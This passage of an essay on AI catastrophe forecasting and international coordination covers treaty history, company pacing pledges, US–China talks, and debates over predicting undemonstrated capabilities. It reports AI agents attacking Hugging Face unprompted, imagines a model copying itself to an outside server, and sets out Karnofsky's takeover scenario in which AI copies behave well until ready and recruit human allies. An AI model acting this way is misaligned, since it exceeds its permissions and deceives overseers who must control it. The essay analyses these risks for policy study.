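Commercial gains make AI development harder to restrain than CFC production was. A chemical company could sell a different refrigerant, but AI companies have no comparable replacement for more capable AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its new shareholders presumably expect growth. The closest substitute is existing AI, which both Plan A and the MIRI draft would let people keep using.

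Private companies also have much of the information that governments would need. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that officials depended on nuclear scientists to understand deterrence during the Cold War and will depend on AI laboratories in the same way. But many of those scientists worked for their governments, while most leading AI researchers work for companies that would lose money if officials became alarmed.

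AI may also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty nine years after talks began. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, and the newest American nuclear submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find, might be obsolete before the last of them went to sea. A treaty that listed particular capabilities or weapons could go out of date just as quickly.

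Nobody knows where the danger begins, either. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam draws on climate experiments in which players can pay to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to pay too little, and so has less reason to pay. Two governments that agree AI is dangerous could fail to cooperate in the same way if one thinks the danger is five years away and the other thinks it is fifty.

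In one respect, AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb has no goals of its own and gives the country that builds it power over its rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as the country it was meant to defeat. If leaders believed this, they would have a selfish reason to hold back, much as CFC-producing countries had one to protect their own citizens from ultraviolet light.

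So far, they don't seem to believe it strongly enough. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Someone who thinks this will treat AI as the Soviet Union treated the bomb.

### Where AI coordination stood in December 2026

Company leaders and heads of state have made many more statements about controlling AI than promises, and few of the promises are enforceable.

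AI company employees published an open letter in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
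2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is harder because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Amodei says some useful forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

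In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Such an agreement can give the public information it would not otherwise have. But if Anthropic broke its promises, METR could only report it.

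Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, asking Congress for five kinds of rules. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that these include a government power to halt development of models too powerful to contain, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic promises to wait 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts improving itself.

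On Häggström's assumption, six 14-day waits under the promise made by Amodei's company would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the law Amodei wants would add roughly a year to a year and a half. That is close to the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk, so the law might provide the time he thinks is necessary. Both totals are generous, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

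OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also want common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. This is the same problem as in the race model. But the companies don't yet agree on what to limit. The software developer Manton Reece observes in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) that Amodei is more worried about how fast AI improves, and OpenAI about how much smarter than people it becomes.

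Neither proposal satisfies people who want AI development to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

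The White House has also obtained promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The leaders of the United States and China met in Washington in September but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Both governments did announce a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), make almost identical commitments and set the next exchange for November at the latest. Neither text limits what either country may build.

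A hotline works best if both sides agree on when to use it. Mengesha points out that the IAEA provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries can quickly understand each other. AI has no equivalent, and its accidents are harder to classify. A model that copies itself to an outside server but does nothing further might look like a minor bug to one government and an emergency to the other.

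US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials set the next exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report published before that date by Taiwan's UDN. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

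Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this appeared in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding. The understanding also covers only military uses of AI, so both countries could honour it and still race to build superintelligence.

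Some legally binding rules make the United States and China compete harder. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Congress is also considering closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The tracking is meant to keep America ahead, but better records of where chips go would also help inspectors if the two countries ever agreed to count them.

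US AI law could change in 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill. Trump might veto it. He has promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

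Prominent Chinese experts also oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said China shouldn't restrict its industry unnecessarily. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that another expert, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. The experts were open to working with the United States on safety, which is enough common ground for the incident channel but not for Plan A.

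### What this means for the estimates

The record gives little reason to expect a strong agreement soon. Most treaties outside trade and finance have disappointed, and the United States and China haven't agreed to any limit on AI development or any inspection of each other's data centres. *AI 2040* puts the odds of Plan A at 3–15%, which doesn't look too low.

Weak agreements sometimes become strong ones quickly. In March 1985, governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that didn't require anyone to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. A US–China dialogue on AI that imposes no duties could be a similar first step. It could also stay weak, like the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors more than fifty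 years after it was signed. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

A frightening event helped in the ozone case, but the attack on Hugging Face has so far led to essays and voluntary promises, not a federal law. The attack was also much harder to interpret than the ozone hole, which anyone could see on a map. People can reasonably disagree about whether misbehaving agents are an early sign of catastrophe or a fault that engineers will fix.

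All of this is much stronger evidence about whether a strong agreement will happen than about how much one would reduce the risk. For example, Lifland estimates that a verified slowdown would reduce takeover risk by 47 percentage points, and that estimate would not change if the slowdown were half as likely to happen.

Lifland's estimate already allows for some chance that an agreement collapses, and the historical record can inform that part of it. Anyone who concludes from the Iran deal that collapse is more likely than Lifland thinks should expect a smaller reduction in risk.

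How much an agreement reduces the risk also depends on what researchers could do with the extra time. Chemists knew which chemicals were destroying the ozone layer and that it would recover if people stopped making them, but AI researchers don't know how to make a superintelligence safe. The United States and China could keep an agreement perfectly for ten years and researchers might still not have an answer. We can't tell from earlier treaties how likely that is.

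## Can an argument rely on capabilities that do not exist yet?

A ten-year slowdown is worthwhile only if AI would otherwise become dangerous and researchers could use the time to make it safe. Both are predictions about AI systems that nobody has built. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) compares an AI system that could develop its own successor to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head. He says this class of technology "has never existed before" but believes it could arrive within two years.

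Some readers will think Clark's own account is a reason not to take his forecast seriously, since people can imagine any number of frightening machines and governments can't prepare for all of them.

### A strict rule and a milder one

A strict rule would allow an argument about risk to rely on a capability only if somebody has demonstrated it or a known mechanism leads to it. This would exclude most imagined machines. A milder rule would allow undemonstrated capabilities but give them low or vague probabilities.

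Suppose an AI system that could run a research laboratory without human help would bring a 40% chance of catastrophe (an invented number). Someone following the milder rule might estimate a 1% to 10% chance that such a system will exist within ten years, which would add 0.4 to 4 percentage points to the total risk. Even 0.4 points is about as large as the median superforecaster's entire estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Someone following the strict rule would leave the system out, which has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero.

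The strict rule gives outsiders something to check and stops people from winning arguments by assuming ever more powerful machines. But it is hard to say what counts as a known mechanism. A chip that can prove its approximate location would clearly qualify. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a query within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the computer that sent it. A lie detector that works on superhuman AI would not qualify, because nobody knows how to build one.

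Self-improving AI is somewhere in between. AI systems already write software and help with AI research, but nobody knows whether more improvements of the same kind will produce one that can do the whole job. The human brain proves that a physical object can do research, but birds also proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. People who accept the strict rule could therefore still disagree about whether Clark's forecast satisfies it.

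### Popper's argument against predicting history

The best-known philosophical support for the strict rule comes from Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, Marxism above all, that claimed to have found laws of historical development and to know what stage came next. naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument from Popper's preface, which runs roughly as follows:

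1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. Therefore, historicism (the search for such a theory) has a misconceived aim.

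The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper thought this step was nearly self-evident, because we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. Someone in 1957 who could describe exactly how the internet would work would already have made many of the discoveries behind it. He also claimed to have a formal proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

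In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it concerns something nobody can know yet. An astronomer who gives the date of the next eclipse is making a prediction. Someone in 1900 who described the energy supply of 2000 would have been prophesying, because nobody had yet conceived of nuclear power. Deutsch thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism, since prophets can see the problems ahead but not the discoveries that will solve them. That may be true of food shortages, but with AI the unknown discoveries might also create the problem.

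Popper's argument does rule something out. Nobody can now write down the training method that will produce the first superintelligence, or the technique that will align it. But a person can often foresee a result without foreseeing how it will come about. A chess novice who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing, even though he can't predict his opponent's moves. (If he could, he would be a much better player.)

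Popper also accepted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, then Y will happen", and thought most predictions in natural science were like this. Much of the case for AI risk is also conditional. Someone can argue that systems with certain abilities and goals would be able to seize power without claiming to know when, or whether, anyone will build them. But to forecast a catastrophe, they must also estimate how likely those conditions are, and Popper's acceptance of conditional predictions doesn't help with that.

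An argument can also rely on physical limits and on lower bounds for future capabilities. No future discovery is likely to let a chip in Shenzhen respond to a computer in London within two milliseconds. And unless people lose knowledge or access, hackers in 2030 will be able to do at least what hackers can do now.

Arguments that rely on trends are harder to defend. Popper argued that a trend is not a law, because it can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, unlike human society. Similarly, in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper says that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, won't teach you that caterpillars turn into butterflies.

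This is a good objection to using a trend line to predict the year superintelligence will arrive, but a weaker one to modest forecasts. Understanding Society (2009), a blog on the philosophy of social science, considers projecting stable trends into the near future the most defensible kind of social prediction, though it warns that such trends sometimes break. It also defends forecasts of limited outcomes that assign probabilities to a range of possibilities. A forecast that next year's AI models will be better at programming than this year's has a much firmer basis than a description of the world in 2060, even though both could be wrong.

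So Popper's argument justifies wide uncertainty about dates and methods, as the milder rule recommends. It doesn't justify leaving undemonstrated capabilities out.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the leading current version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies must turn new methods into products and people must then reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories.

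Part of the essay sounds like Popper. Narayanan and Kapoor say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They therefore decline to look beyond the next stage of AI. The analogy seems weak in that nobody in 1780 was raising money to build a computer, while AI companies say openly that they are trying to automate AI research. A forecaster already knows their goal and only has to judge whether the companies will reach it.

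Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold the strict view. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubt that capable systems will gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. They argue that organisations try out a new system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove most of the uncertainty.

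*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2040* forecasters at AI Futures Project, replies that this distinction is incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, just as they would for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were at or below 16%, and a quarter were at or above 40%.

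One might argue that relying on the distinction is a problem even if the distinction holds, because the asteroid example supports the opposite conclusion.

Astronomers were unsure whether the asteroid YR4 was harmless, so they kept measuring it until they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments pay for research to reduce the uncertainty about AI. They disagree with the AI Futures Project mostly about what else to do while waiting for the results.

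The AI Futures Project compares waiting for proof with the early response to Covid-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who noted that the world rarely changes so quickly. The growthers were right. This example counts against demanding proof of an outcome even when the mechanism is visible. It doesn't count against the strict rule, because the virus was already spreading from person to person and the way epidemics grow was well known. The project also admits that it picked a case where the worriers were right, unlike in the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

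Narayanan and Kapoor make testable predictions. They say AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have looked like the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later beat them, and teams of superforecasters with better tools did better still.

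That history is a good reason to expect some improvement, but we can't tell from it how much improvement is left. The persuasion forecast will also be hard to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a test in which AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity shows much, since people often give to charity anyway, and nobody can ethically run an experiment in which AI tries to ruin its subjects' lives.

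In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes the normal-technology framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The qualification is significant because Clark expects something like a discontinuity.

### Arguing with fewer assumptions

Some people who worry about AI have tried to make arguments that rely less on superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

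He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Developers need far more computation to train such a system than to run it. Once training ends, they can use the same chips to run many copies:

number of copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Suppose training takes 10^30 FLOP and each copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the chips could run roughly 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to use the chips more efficiently.

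People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems could avoid this by behaving well until they were ready, and by persuading or paying human allies to rent property for them. He doesn't think competition between AI companies would help much if the systems cooperated against people.

The argument requires a system that matches skilled people in all areas, though not superintelligence. It also requires the copies to want to defeat humanity and to work together. Karnofsky assumes both at this stage so that he can ask only whether they would win. The number of copies is also uncertain. If each copy used 100 times as much computation, perhaps because it had to reason at length, the same chips could run only about 3 million, enough to staff an enormous company but far fewer than the number of humans. Copies of one system may also share the same weaknesses, so a method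 that caught one of them might catch them all.

Another approach starts from things that have already happened. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. If watching one caterpillar tells you nothing about butterflies, it makes sense to look for other caterpillars. Here are some of his weighted averages over a 50-year period:

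| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| The rise of much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |

Depending on how Freitas-Groff combined the classes, his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimate of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe lies somewhere between the two ranges, because people could permanently lose control without dying out.

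It may seem odd that past inventions could imply a 3.9% risk when none of them has caused extinction. The figure depends on a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The version he uses amounts to adding half a disaster and half a non-disaster to the record. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, this gives:

estimated chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5/(n + 1)

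If you count nine past inventions as threatening, the estimate is 5%. If you count 99, it is 0.5%. Adding one hypothetical disaster and one non-disaster to the record, rather than half of each, gives about 9% and 1%. So the result depends heavily on which inventions you count and on a starting assumption that you can't test against the record. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be around to count an invention that had killed everyone.

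Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the comparisons are still informative. They show, for example, that people who expect AI to treat humans as humans have treated other animals should be much more worried than people who compare it with an asteroid. They also show that someone can estimate the risk at a few percent without describing how a superintelligence would work. But they can't show that superhuman AI belongs in any of the groups it is compared with.

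### Moonshine and molecular machines

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reasons, since physicists could split atoms by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed, so they put in far more energy than they got out. Rutherford was right by the strict rule, because nobody had demonstrated a way around this problem or knew of a mechanism that would provide one.

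The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, and it annoyed him. While walking in London soon afterwards, he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. After about 80 doublings, the chain would have split as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

Szilard made a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, but he didn't know whether any such element existed. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He spent years testing the wrong elements, and by December 1938 he had almost given up. That month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A team in Chicago produced a controlled chain reaction four years later.

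Early in 1939, Enrico Fermi, who would later lead that team, still called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent wasn't remote if they might die of it. Both men thought the capability was unlikely and disagreed only about whether an unlikely danger deserved attention.

We remember Szilard because he was right, but other scientists with clever mechanisms have predicted less accurately. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. He expected them to bring great wealth but warned that self-copying versions might consume the living world.

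Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought such assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they moved. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that his machines didn't need fingers, just as the ribosomes in living cells don't need them to assemble proteins from smaller molecules. Smalley replied that biological machinery works in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his assemblers wouldn't copy biology that closely.

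Neither man persuaded the other, and more than twenty years later nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or shown that one is impossible. Both accepted that ribosomes work, but they disagreed about whether ribosomes were a mechanism that led to assemblers, which is the judgement the strict rule requires. Drexler's proposal also shows that a capability can look physically possible for decades without getting much closer. The idea still appears in forecasts about AI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written by people on both sides of the debate, lists "nanofactories" among the things that some of them think AI could bring within a decade.

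### How well have people predicted AI?

Past AI forecasts include large errors in both directions. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of achieving a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Someone who makes many forecasts at 2% should expect some of those events to happen, but both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several standard tests.

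Even a forecaster who expected fast progress predicted some events too late. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right, though the reviewer worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario and so isn't neutral. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared by the time of the 2025 review. In the later scenario, *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department doesn't sign major contracts with AI companies until late 2026, but according to the AI Futures Project, it signed contracts worth $800 million in the summer of 2025.

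Heads of AI companies have made the opposite mistake of expecting capabilities too soon. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three of their forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026.

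These errors fit a pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Progress came sooner than forecast mostly on tasks with clear scores, such as games and mathematics problems, and later than forecast across the whole economy, where people have to change how they work. A handful of memorable forecasts can't establish the pattern, and missing a deadline by a year or two is a small error if the capability then arrives. Company leaders also benefit when investors believe that progress will be fast.

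It is also hard to decide what a successful forecast means. Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system could pass all of those exams and still be unable to run a company. So the Olympiad result is strong evidence that people underestimated progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence about how soon AI could take over the world.

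This record doesn't support a rule of ignoring capabilities that haven't been demonstrated, since several arrived years before most forecasters expected them. It also doesn't support confident predictions of when a capability will arrive.

### Hopes that rest on missing capabilities

Plans for making AI safe also depend on things nobody has demonstrated. Plan A relies on AI systems that can do most of the work of solving alignment, and on people being able to tell whether the solution is right. It would also benefit from reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet. An indefinite halt avoids relying on AI systems to do the research, but it needs human researchers to solve alignment eventually, perhaps with the help of genetic engineering.

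Sceptics make hopeful assumptions too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will invent new ways to control AI as it advances. Engineers have often made dangerous machines safer, so this is a reasonable guess, but it is a forecast about future knowledge. If predicting computers in 1780 was futile, it is hard to see how anyone can count on control methods that don't exist yet.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, starting by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. That doesn't show that the goal was impossible, just as Szilard's failed experiments didn't show that chain reactions were impossible.

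Anyone who applies the strict rule should apply it to hopes as well as fears. If expert-level AI is too speculative to worry about, it is also too speculative to rely on for alignment research. An example with invented numbers shows how these hopes and fears are connected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers build expert-level AI in the next ten years, and no risk of takeover if they don't. If they do, the risk is 60% in a race and 20% in a slowdown where AI systems help with alignment. The overall risk is then 30% in a race and 10% in a slowdown, a difference of 20 percentage points.

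Someone who gives expert-level AI only a 10% chance would put the risk at 6% without the slowdown and 2% with it, a difference of 4 points. Their doubt shrinks the risk and the slowdown's benefit by the same factor, so the slowdown still removes two-thirds of the risk. Someone else might expect AI systems to become dangerous but doubt that they could help with alignment. If that doubt raised their estimate of the risk with the slowdown from 20% to 50%, the slowdown would remove only a sixth of the risk.

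There is reason to doubt predictions that future AI will help with safety more than predictions that it will be dangerous. Developers can check whether an AI system has made a program run faster, but they may not be able to check whether it has found a method that will keep a superintelligence safe. AI might therefore become good at building stronger AI before it becomes good at alignment. Safety tools also need to be ready in time. If a plan depends on three untested tools, and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready, the chance that all three will be ready is about 34%.

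The same arithmetic applies to arguments for catastrophe, which also have several steps. Carlsmith's argument has six, and a person who thinks each is fairly likely may still assign a modest probability to all six being true. Multiplying the probabilities in only one of the two kinds of argument would be unfair.

Popper would probably have been suspicious of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he opposed large-scale social planning because planners would have to allow for discoveries they couldn't foresee. He preferred small changes that people could correct if they went wrong. Plan A's stepwise ceiling on AI capabilities partly fits this advice, but the plan would also rebuild the AI industry around a decade-long agreement between rivals, which would be a very large change. Counting chips and installing cameras in data centres would require no new science, and governments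 could find out fairly quickly whether they worked.

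## How should unforeseen technologies change the estimates?

Forecasters can assign probabilities to a range of arrival dates for a foreseen capability, such as a lie detector for advanced AI, but not for a technology nobody has thought of. Someone listing future dangers in 1900 could have guessed at dates for bombing from the air, but would not have listed computer viruses.

Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge applies fully to unforeseen technologies. A forecaster may still be able to estimate how dangerous they are as a group, just as a household can save for repairs without knowing what will break.

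### A number for the unknown

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that some unforeseen human-made danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. He gives a separate estimate of about 1 in 50 for miscellaneous dangers that people have thought of, such as nanotechnology, lasting dystopia and microbes from other planets. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's estimate for unforeseen dangers is about 33 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change.

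Ord says his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen dangers, that means roughly 1% to 10%. This is a reasonable defence of giving a number, because a reader can't tell whether "a serious risk" means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. But the commentary expresses doubt that anyone can know even the order of magnitude, and a commenter adds that these events are too rare and too distant to test Ord's accuracy.

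Unforeseen dangers affect residual risk much more than they affect the achievable reduction. In an invented example, good institutions lower AI risk from 20% to 5%. If there is also an unrelated 1 in 30 danger that the institutions don't affect, total risk falls from 22.7% to 8.2%. The added danger raises the residual risk from 5% to 8.2%, but shrinks the reduction only from 15 percentage points to 14.5. If the institutions also halved the unforeseen danger, the reduction would be about 16 points.

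### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Technologies can't be uninvented, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck rather than careful policy.

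Bostrom changes the story of Szilard's walk in London to show what a black ball might look like. Suppose Szilard had realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Eventually extortionists, people seeking revenge and a few who were just curious would start destroying cities.

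Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
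- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. This threshold is far short of an existential catastrophe, so the chance that his hypothesis is true is not an estimate of existential risk. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

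His four types of vulnerability call for different protection:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
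| A technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated people would use it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone takes it |

Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds that none works in general. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when other scientists make the same discovery, and governments can't confiscate every pane of glass. The threat of punishment won't stop someone who is willing to die.

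Even halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the supply of attackers would then prevent devastation in only about 6% of cases. Bostrom concludes that only very strong preventive policing and global governance would protect against most "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

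Advanced AI currently fits the table's second row best, because companies and governments have strong reasons to build it despite the danger. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might create this problem. Plan A and the MIRI draft are both forms of global governance. AI would move to the first row if better algorithms let people build a superintelligence on a few machines at home.

### Feasibility and tyranny

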